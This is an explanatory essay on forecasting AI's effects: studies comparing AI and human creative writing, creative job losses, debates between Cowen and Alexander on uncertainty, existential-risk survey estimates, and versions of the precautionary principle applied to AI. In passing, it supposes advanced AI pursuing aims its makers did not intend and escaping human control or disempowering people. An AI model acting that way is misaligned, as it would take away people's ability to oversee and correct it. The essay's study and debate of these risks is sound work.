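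Some of this soon looked wrong. They had suggested that the language models of 2023 might already be near the upper limit, but in 2026 AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so these results don't settle whether AI could have thought of *Fountain*. Still, the new forecast had the same weakness as the old one. It described the obstacles facing the methods of the day, held only "in the absence of major breakthroughs", and gave no estimate of how likely a breakthrough was.

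### Can AI do the work?

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared AI with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programs. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro and Ottessa Moshfegh. Writers and models received the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage. The 28 writers and 131 ordinary readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing which came from AI. No writer judged their own work.

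When the models had only instructions, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of 150 pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately for 30 living authors, training it further on each author's complete works. After that, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62 percent of 90 pairs. With so few pairs, chance alone could move that figure by about ten points either way, so the AI's lead may be small. But chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 17 percent to 62, even allowing for the smaller set of authors.

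This result counts against the claim that "average input yields average output". In 2023 Frey and Osborne said that AI would need to learn from small, expert collections before it could do better than average work, and that nobody could say when this would happen. A model from 2024 learned in roughly this way when it was fine-tuned on a single author's books, although it had first learned from a huge general collection.

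*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports an experiment that included 516 general readers. When the models were given only instructions, without fine-tuning, general readers tended to prefer the AI passages for quality, while trained readers favored the human passages by between six and eight to one. But general readers agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance, whereas trained readers agreed moderately well. These results therefore don't show that the public has a settled preference for AI writing.

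*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier comparisons with a similar pattern. Professional writers beat AI in both studies judged by literary experts, but AI won in both studies judged by average readers, including one that compared it with famous poets such as Shakespeare. A headline that AI writes better or worse than people therefore means little unless the reader knows who the judges were.

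Psychologists' tests of creativity give mixed results too. In word-association tests reported in *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), leading models scored about as well as the general public, but the best person outscored the best model, 0.850 to 0.825. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models beat people at most kinds of inventive language, though people were slightly better at making up euphemisms and their opposites. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) describes a comparison with 100,000 people in which GPT-4 was better at naming unrelated words but worse at creative writing. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls such findings contradictory and suggests differences in method as the likely reason.

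All three models in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment date from 2024, and there seems to be no similar blind test of 2026 models against trained writers. The 82.7 percent result is therefore weak evidence that current AI cannot write well from instructions. The experiment also left out much of what authors do, since the researchers chose the style and content and nobody had to sustain a plot for 300 pages.

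Even if each AI-written passage is good, thousands of them may resemble one another. Dong and Yakura (2026) argue in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* that the differences between people produce a kind of group creativity that models cannot sustain.

### Have creative workers lost their jobs?

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, found that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the last year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses, and this time there was no general recession. Politano adds that it is extremely hard to prove how many of the losses AI caused, partly because media companies are reluctant to reveal how they use it. The timing doesn't settle this either, because losses also averaged roughly 50,000 a year over the first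 three years, when AI tools were much weaker, and that period included the Hollywood strikes of 2023.

A better way to look for an effect is to compare artists whose work AI could do with artists whose work it could not. A study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, summarized by the polling company Gallup, did this with American data up to 2024. Composers' work, for example, was highly exposed to AI, while dancers' work was hardly exposed. Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields* reports that earnings in the exposed occupations had not fallen behind, although some of those occupations had slower job growth in 2023. Semafor's *AI is not replacing artists but is changing how they work* reports that the most exposed artists worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022. These findings are good evidence against a collapse by 2024, but they can't rule out a later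 one.

British job advertisements also showed no collapse. *Demand for Creativity and AI Skills in the Post-ChatGPT Labour Market* (Wang, Baksy and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 168 million of them from 2016 to 2024. Where employers in a given occupation and area asked for more AI skills, they also tended to ask for more creativity, and the link grew stronger after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't show that AI increased the demand for creative people, since demand for both skills could have risen for other reasons. Job advertisements also exclude most freelance commissions.

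Freelancers report more damage. In a survey by the Association of Illustrators, almost half of British illustrators had lost work to AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). In a University of Cambridge survey in early 2025, 39 percent of the 258 published novelists surveyed said AI had already reduced their income. The Brighter Side's *Half of surveyed UK novelists fear AI could replace their work entirely* quotes the lead researcher, Clementine Collett, as saying that many authors rely on freelance copywriting and translation work, which is drying up. The Nesta report had estimated the risk of automation in Britain's translation industry at 5.8 percent.

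The losses were less common in a Japanese survey with 24,991 responses. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12 percent of creative workers had lost at least a tenth of their income to AI over the past year. Part of the gap may come from differences in the survey questions, since an illustrator can lose one commission without losing a tenth of her income. All of these figures are self-reported, and people who have lost work may be more likely to respond.

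What a job involves can also change without affecting employment figures, because the worker is still employed. The Straits Times' *Hired to draw, told to prompt* describes Ain Moses, a Malaysian graduate who joined a textbook publisher as an illustrator and found that her work was to write instructions for an image generator.

In 2023, Frey and Osborne expected something like this. They compared generative AI with Uber, which let drivers who barely knew a city compete with experienced taxi drivers. Frey and two other researchers had found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber entered a city, though the number of jobs did not fall. Frey and Osborne thought AI would similarly help less skilled writers and designers undercut more skilled ones. So far their prediction fits the evidence better than mass replacement does, but the best data are two years old.

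### Does one surprise make every forecast doubtful?

Experts were wrong about art, so the useful question is how much less one should trust them now. Some people conclude that experts may be wrong about anything, which is literally true but not very useful, because it was also true before the surprise.

Frey and Osborne were less wrong about writers than people often suppose. Their 3.8 percent was the chance that computers could do every task in the job, and writers still do many things besides producing text. They were more clearly wrong about the order in which jobs would be automated, because they expected creative work to be safe and transport workers to be among the first replaced. Automation came sooner than they expected in creative work and later in transport, so their errors give no reason to assume that the next surprise will also come early.

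A simple calculation shows how much one surprise should change an opinion. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that experts are good at ranking tasks by how soon AI will do them. If the experts are good at this, a task they call safe has a 10 percent chance of being automated early. If they are bad at it, the chance is 50 percent. The overall chance is therefore 18 percent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5). After one "safe" task is automated early, the chance that the experts are good at ranking drops to 44 percent, and the chance that the next "safe" task will be automated early rises to 32 percent. That is a large change, but most "safe" tasks would still not be automated early.

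Writing, illustration and music should count as one surprise, because models' ability to learn from finished work made all three easier to automate. Someone who picked this forecast because it failed should also update less on it, as with the famous stories about skeptics. But Frey and Osborne published their ranking in advance and many people relied on it, so it is better evidence than an offhand remark.

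When predicting which tasks AI will do next, including physical ones, people should therefore treat a wider range of answers as plausible. If companies manage to record or simulate enough skilled movement, robots may improve as suddenly as image generators did. If they don't, plumbing could remain a human job for decades. Career advice that sends everyone toward one supposedly safe kind of work is risky, because a single advance can expose all of it to automation at once.

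The surprise does not support any particular date for AI that can do everything people do. AI learned to illustrate earlier than expected and to drive later, but correcting the expected order of tasks doesn't show when AI will be able to do the last one. The surprise is also very weak evidence about catastrophe, which depends on much more than that order.

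## Is deep uncertainty a reason for worry or for calm?

Nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened, and accurate forecasts of AI test results are little evidence of how likely one is. Some people conclude that a danger nobody can estimate is no reason to slow down, while others think it is an excellent reason. Both sides accept the same uncertainty, so uncertainty alone can't settle their disagreement.

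### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI in a blog post of 27 March 2023, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen thinks that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring it. People who lived through such changes in the past could not see where they would lead. Nobody foresaw what fire or fossil fuels would do, and nobody in the early days of printing foresaw the scientific revolution or the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen would still choose to have the printing press.

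He concludes that people should be agnostic about the long run. Every specific future is improbable, including extinction, so people should not single extinction out. He also distrusts how people come to worry about extinction. Describing a disaster takes one sentence, but explaining how a transformed society would hold together takes many, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimists.

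Cowen supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he has funded some of it. He does not say that AI is safe. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old stability is ending whatever people do about AI. He adds that if the United States waits, China may build the technology instead.

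But these are predictions, and so is his statement that the good effects will considerably outweigh the bad. A consistent agnostic could not rely on any of them, and so would have no more reason to go ahead than to hold back.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as saying that a situation is completely uncertain and concluding that it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what would happen, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

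Alexander could not tell what Cowen's best argument was, so he tried three reconstructions. Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep our estimate of the risk near that low base rate. But no alien ship has ever arrived, and nobody has built an AI more intelligent than people in every respect, so using a base rate requires first deciding which past cases are comparable.

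Or perhaps he meant that extinction is only one of, say, 100 possibilities, and so has a 1 percent chance. But anyone could then make the ship look safer by inventing more stories, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries, or traders who need uranium, or that they died long ago. This is the same problem of how to divide up the possibilities. This reading also treats a broad outcome as one detailed story. If there are 1,000 equally likely detailed futures, each has a 0.1 percent chance and is "distant", as Cowen says. But if 50 of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 5 percent.

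Or he may have meant that a scenario has no chance until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans, even though nobody had yet done the studies.

Alexander's position has a weakness too. He says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 percent, but this rule gives contradictory answers depending on how someone lists the possibilities. He also puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and asks Cowen for a number, but he doesn't explain in his post how he reached his own.

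### Inventions and successor species

Alexander gives two base rates to show how little base rates settle here. People have made about 100 major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everyone, so the base rate for inventions is about 0 percent. But he says a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and the earlier species has always been wiped out, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent.

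Neither record justifies such an extreme figure. Laplace's rule of succession, a correction for short records, adds one imaginary case of each outcome. It gives the next invention a 1 in 102 chance of killing everyone, or about 1 percent, and the next successor species a 13 in 14 chance, or 93 percent. The record of inventions is also biased, because nobody would be left to count if one had killed everyone. The species in the other record did not design their successors and could not test them or switch them off. Some may have gradually evolved into the next species rather than being wiped out, and fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* shared a region for nearly half a million years.

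Someone could give some weight to both classes. With Alexander's figures of 0 percent for inventions and 100 percent for successor species, a person who is 95 percent sure that AI belongs with the inventions gets a 5 percent chance of extinction, and a person who is 99.9 percent sure gets 0.1 percent. The result equals the weight given to the successor species, and people can't determine that weight by counting past cases. They need evidence about AI itself, such as whether advanced systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and whether anyone could stop them.

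### What survives of Cowen's argument

Cowen is right that people rarely foresee what a technology will do to society over a century. A technical failure can be easier to foresee. In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer points out that engineers can tell that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change politics. Much of the worry about AI is about technical failures, although nobody understands advanced AI as well as engineers understand reactors.

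His suspicion of long chains of pessimistic argument is also partly justified. Someone who has reached a high estimate mainly by imagining disasters should lower it, because disasters are easy to imagine. But that doesn't determine how far to lower it, and it would be a poor reason to lower it to zero.

Cowen's best point is that anyone who wants to halt AI should compare going ahead with the world a halt would really produce, including its wars, diseases and rival governments, rather than with a safe version of the present. This point would hold even if everyone agreed on the risk, and Alexander's post barely addresses it. But whether the comparison favors going ahead depends on claims that Cowen mostly asserts, such as that international agreement is out of reach. Society could also choose to move more slowly, even if it can't stand still.

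### How far apart the estimates are

Alexander complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1 percent or 33 percent. People who give numbers disagree at least as widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, though they had months to discuss it and could earn money by persuading others.

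The experts were not representative of their fields. According to comments on the announcement, 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about extinction. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Who answers matters even more outside such tournaments. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their average was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event averaged 50.5 percent on a similar question before the event. People who come to an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already.

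| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half: near 0 to 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | All answers: 0% to 100% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | Middle 90 percent: 3.5% to 15.8% |

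The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question as the researchers. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but this is weak evidence that the answers are right. The models were trained on much of the same writing, probably including earlier surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

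Experts disagree more about some AI risks than others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated many kinds of harm. Their typical ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. They disagreed less about dangers with a track record, such as cybercrime, than about misaligned AI, which has no base rate.

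### Too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events, but argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

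Past cases can provide a basis for estimating risk. An insurer who switches to a different set of accident records might change a driver's estimated risk by 20 percent, which is tolerable. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

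A tested theory can also justify a probability estimate, even for an event nobody has seen. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI research leads to a loss of control.

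Without past cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 12 percent estimate from the more worried among the AI experts is at least 100 times the figure from the less worried among the superforecasters. That compares the high end of one group with the low end of the other, while the two medians differ only about eightfold. But an eightfold difference could still change how much a government should be willing to spend.

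They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, but where that burden lies doesn't change the size of the risk.

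### Why a hundred million forecasts?

If some forecasters had proved good at judging rare events, governments could listen to them. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records can't show who has this skill. Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1 percent, so G says 1 percent for an event with a true chance of 0.2 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and F and G forecast different events.

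They are graded by the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who gave rain an 80 percent chance scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry.

F is the better forecaster, but the difference hardly affects the scores. Only one event in 100 has a true chance below 1 percent, and F and G would give the same forecast for all the others. When an event with a 0.2 percent chance doesn't happen, which is almost always the case, G scores only 0.008 points worse than F. F's average advantage is about 0.0025 points on events with a chance below 1 percent and about 0.000025 points on all events.

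Luck matters far more, since the score on a single forecast typically varies by about half a point. Averaging over N forecasts divides this noise by the square root of N. Ignoring constant factors, F's advantage is about the square of G's 1 percent floor, or one in 10,000. The noise shrinks to that size when the square root of N is about 10,000, so N is about 100 million. With the constants included, F needs about two billion forecasts from each to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G. Narayanan and Kapoor put the number at around a trillion for the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

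They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. This is too strong, because the huge number of questions required depends on how they set up the comparison. If F and G answered the same questions, luck on the common events would affect both equally, and about 140,000 questions would be enough. If all of them concerned events with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,400 would be enough, and researchers could realistically collect that many.

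But a good record on 1,400 rare events, such as plane crashes and bank failures, might be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections probably doesn't carry over to predicting aliens.

They also say the logarithmic score pushes estimates up, because it penalizes anyone who gave a very low probability to something that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of a disaster is probably 0.01 percent but allows a one in ten chance that it is 10 percent. She will score best on average by reporting about 1 percent, a hundred times the figure she thinks most likely. But this doesn't distort her estimate. An insurer who was equally unsure about a group of houses should also charge for a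 1 percent risk, because on average about 1 percent of them would burn.

### Judgments without numbers

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who refuse to give a probability still judge how likely something is, but in words that others can't check. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. The two also mention an American official who called herself a techno-optimist with an estimate of 15 percent, which they say is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That puts an optimist's estimate at around 0.015 percent, so they seem to have at least a rough scale in mind.

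Hickman imagines a skeptic who gives AI a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The skeptic also sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in 1,000. Hickman uses the example to show that using numbers makes it clear what would change someone's mind, but she doesn't mention that the skeptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1 percent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's original estimate. Nobody could have noticed this contradiction if the skeptic had only called the risk "negligible" and said that an attack would make her "more concerned".

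This is a good argument for writing numbers down, but a forecaster's numbers can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong by a factor of 100.

Aryeh Englander raised a different problem in a comment at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. He asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk if the estimates are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk turned out to be high. His point was that unreliable estimates could be too low as well as too high. He didn't claim that this justified restrictions.

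Another reader of the essay pointed out that it is often unclear what forecasters assume when they estimate the risk. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI is dangerous only because of what people do, and developers already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. A forecaster who says 1 percent may therefore mean 1 percent given all the precautions she expects. If a government dropped those precautions because of her estimate, the estimate would no longer be accurate.

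### Is a one percent chance enough?

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks people can skip most of this dispute, because even a small risk justifies some action. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he gives what he calls an ultra-minimal argument that people will eventually develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance of this happening within five years. Nobody, he argues, can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. Credible near-term risks of this kind deserve urgent research and precautions, so he concludes that AI does too. He leaves open which precautions to take.

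His 1 percent is the chance of getting the technology, not the chance of extinction. If superintelligence had a 1 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone once it arrived, the risk of extinction would be 0.1 percent, which might still be worth acting on.

A commenter objected that 1 percent is far too high. The commenter argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades or never, so any particular decade should start with a much lower probability, and that current language models are not on the way to it. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI is improving fast enough to surprise almost everyone. The commenter replied that computing had also seemed to be advancing quickly in 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer, but the first general-purpose electronic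 computer took another century. Chappell thought Lovelace could reasonably have been 99 percent sure that progress would soon run into an obstacle, which would still have left a 1 percent chance that it would not.

A skeptic who puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years well below 1 percent has to be very sure that current methods won't lead to it. Someone who gives those methods a 5 percent chance of leading to superintelligence, and in that case a 20 percent chance of getting there within ten years, has already reached 1 percent. The mathematical proofs that AI produced later in 2026 make it harder to be that sure.

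The commenter's better objection to the conclusion was that many companies and universities already work on AI safety, and that research on a technology that doesn't exist yet may achieve little. Chappell's argument shows at most that the risk deserves attention, not that more money would reduce it.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes treating 1 percent as a minimum probability. In large systems, probabilities are often very close to 0 or 1. The chance that 20 fair coins all land on heads is less than one in a million, and with 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. An estimate of 1 percent for the 40 coins would be too high by a factor of about ten billion.

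Some risks deserve extremely low probabilities, and a disaster doesn't deserve 1 percent just because it is conceivable. The calculated chance that 40 coins all land heads is about one in a trillion, but that figure is only as reliable as the assumption that the coins are fair. If there is a one in a million chance that someone has swapped in 40 two-headed coins, the chance of getting all heads is about one in a million, which is a million times higher. Nobody has a model of advanced AI that they can check the way they can check coins. And even if the true chance of an AI catastrophe is close to either 0 or 1, someone who doesn't know which should give an estimate in between.

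### Warnings that did not come true

People have warned about AI for years and no catastrophe has followed, which makes new warnings easier to dismiss. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

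The doctor said only that each dose might be dangerous, and a safe outcome doesn't refute that. Alexander thinks critics of a proposed California AI safety law made the patient's mistake when they argued that people had also worried about smaller AI models, which turned out to be harmless.

Commenters at Astral Codex Ten objected that the story assumes the drug has a lethal dose, and that Alexander similarly assumes AI will become dangerous at some point. One asked after how many safe doses the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless.

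We can answer this with a calculation. Suppose the drug has a 50 percent chance of being harmless and a 50 percent chance of becoming lethal somewhere in the next ten doublings of the dose, each equally likely.

| Safe doublings so far | Chance that a lethal dose lies ahead | Chance that the next doubling kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

The patient is right that each safe dose makes the drug more likely to be harmless. The doctor is also right that each doubling is more dangerous than the last, because fewer doublings remain in which the lethal dose could lie. If the patient survives the tenth, the doctor should drop the warning. With AI, nobody knows how many doublings there are, or whether to measure them in computing power, years or something else.

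Some warnings don't deserve this patience. Alexander invents a character called Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. The danger doesn't automatically grow with each election, as it does with each increase in a dose, so Penny should not expect her warning to come true eventually.

How much a failed warning should count against someone depends mostly on how confident they were. Alexander compares two views about Western weapons for Ukraine. On one view, each new type of weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon, and on the other it has no chance. If someone starts out undecided between them, three new types of weapon without a nuclear attack should only lower the probability of the worried view from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. If the worried view had given a 90 percent chance each time, its probability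 would fall to about 0.1 percent.

Many warnings about AI give neither a probability nor a date, which makes them as hard to score as dismissals without a probability or a deadline. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten asked which prediction of AI danger had ever been proved false, and another said that the predictions about AGI were too vague to be falsified. Suppose someone instead gives each new AI model a 2 percent chance of causing a specified disaster within a year. After ten models without such a disaster, she has lost very little credibility, because she gave that result an 82 percent chance. If she had said 50 percent each time, she would have given that result a chance of one in 1,024, and people should stop trusting her estimates. People would still have to judge for themselves whether the eleventh model is dangerous.

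## What does the precautionary principle require?

Regulators often have to decide about a technology before anyone can tell how dangerous it is. In the past, many of them treated a lack of proof as a reason to delay action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it damages the lungs, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. The precautionary principle is meant to prevent such delays. Its published versions require quite different things, though people often cite it as if it were a single rule.

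### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in June 1992. It says that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against that damage.

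This version is weak because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone can comply without taking any precautions, as long as they don't give uncertainty as their reason. A government can also reply that a proposed measure isn't cost-effective.

A stronger version came from 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. They said that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). The harm doesn't have to be serious or irreversible. Their version also calls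 on people to act, while Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for not acting. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

A reasonable reading of this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a company has to show its product is safe to some agreed standard, instead of its opponents having to show harm. Critics sometimes take it to require proof that the product is absolutely safe, which nobody could give. A practical argument for putting the burden on the company is that it then has a reason to study its product, whereas a company that can sell until someone proves harm has a reason not to look. The argument applies well to AI developers, who can examine their unreleased models much more easily than outsiders can.

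### Three parts of every version

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson showed how to compare versions of the precautionary principle. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he found that each has three parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what people should then do. Changing any part produces a different rule.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
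| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| UN World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects on nature | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | The harm is merely possible | Take the proposed precaution |

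Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that might help someone make a dangerous virus, and the tests are inconclusive. If we extend these environmental rules to AI, the Rio version stops the government from using the inconclusive tests as a reason to delay affordable safeguards. Under the Wingspread version, the company has to take precautions and show to some standard that the release is safe. Under the World Charter version, it can't release the model until people fully understand the effects, which may never happen. Someone who says the precautionary principle requires a pause in AI development therefore has to say which version they mean.

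Even "take precautions" can mean several things. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and repairing the damage. In the virus example, these could mean withholding the model, training it to refuse certain requests, stockpiling protective equipment, or setting up a compensation fund.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He considers weak versions such as Rio's sensible and almost a truism, but he objects to the strong form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Sunstein argues that this rule gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so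 the rule forbids them all. The more common complaint is that the rule is too cautious.

Suppose an AI system that detects infections early in hospital patients would save 10,000 lives a year. Some researchers have a speculative but scientifically respectable fear that it could fail in every hospital at once and kill many patients. The strong form of the principle therefore forbids releasing it. It also forbids delaying the release for two years to run more tests, because 20,000 people would die whom the system would have saved. Releasing it in half the hospitals is forbidden too, because 10,000 of those people would still die and some of the danger would remain.

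Sunstein thinks the rule seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to assume that the natural state of things is safe. In the hospital example, a death caused by the AI system would probably make the news, while a death from an infection that the system would have detected would look ordinary.

A defender of the strong form could reply that the Wingspread Statement applies to an "activity", and that a delay isn't one. That reply would remove the contradiction, but only by ignoring the 20,000 deaths. It also fits badly with the rest of the statement, which requires people to examine all the alternatives, including no action. Once they do, comparing the alternatives determines what they should do, and the rule adds little.

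### Two ways to repair the principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. He imagines a choice between two options with unknown odds. Option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner drew on the work of John Rawls, a philosopher of justice, to identify what makes B the sensible choice:

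- Nobody has reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- The riskier option could have an unacceptable outcome.
- People care little about what they give up by being cautious.
- The threats are realistic.

When all four conditions hold, Gardiner recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. His version doesn't forbid everything, because it doesn't apply to cases like the hospital system, where caution would lead to thousands of deaths. However, it may not help much with difficult decisions. In *We simply do not know* (2024), Sunstein observes that people should obviously remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. But most real disputes arise because caution would require a large sacrifice.

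Daniel Steel, another philosopher, proposed a version in 2014 that can also apply when caution is expensive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires precautions to be proportional, which means meeting standards of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a rule may not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

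The rule "stop anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe" implies a ban on advanced AI. But a ban could also conceivably cause a catastrophe, for example if a pandemic came that only advanced AI could have stopped. The rule therefore also rules out the ban, so it fails the consistency test.

Steel proposes deciding which harm to prevent, then finding the least demanding standard of evidence at which the rule no longer contradicts itself. For example, one might raise the standard from "conceivable" to "supported by a scientifically plausible explanation". If someone then gave an equally plausible explanation of how a ban would lead to catastrophe, perhaps by driving the research into secret laboratories, people would have to raise the standard again or consider another precaution, such as compulsory testing.

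This answers Sunstein well because it requires advocates of caution to judge their own proposals as strictly as they judge the technology. People will still disagree about how much safety to aim for and which explanations are plausible.

### Does advanced AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that deserves maximin precautionary regulation. The article's conditions for such regulation are a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and costs and benefits that nobody can yet measure. Gardiner's conditions are stricter, and people dispute each of them in the case of AI.

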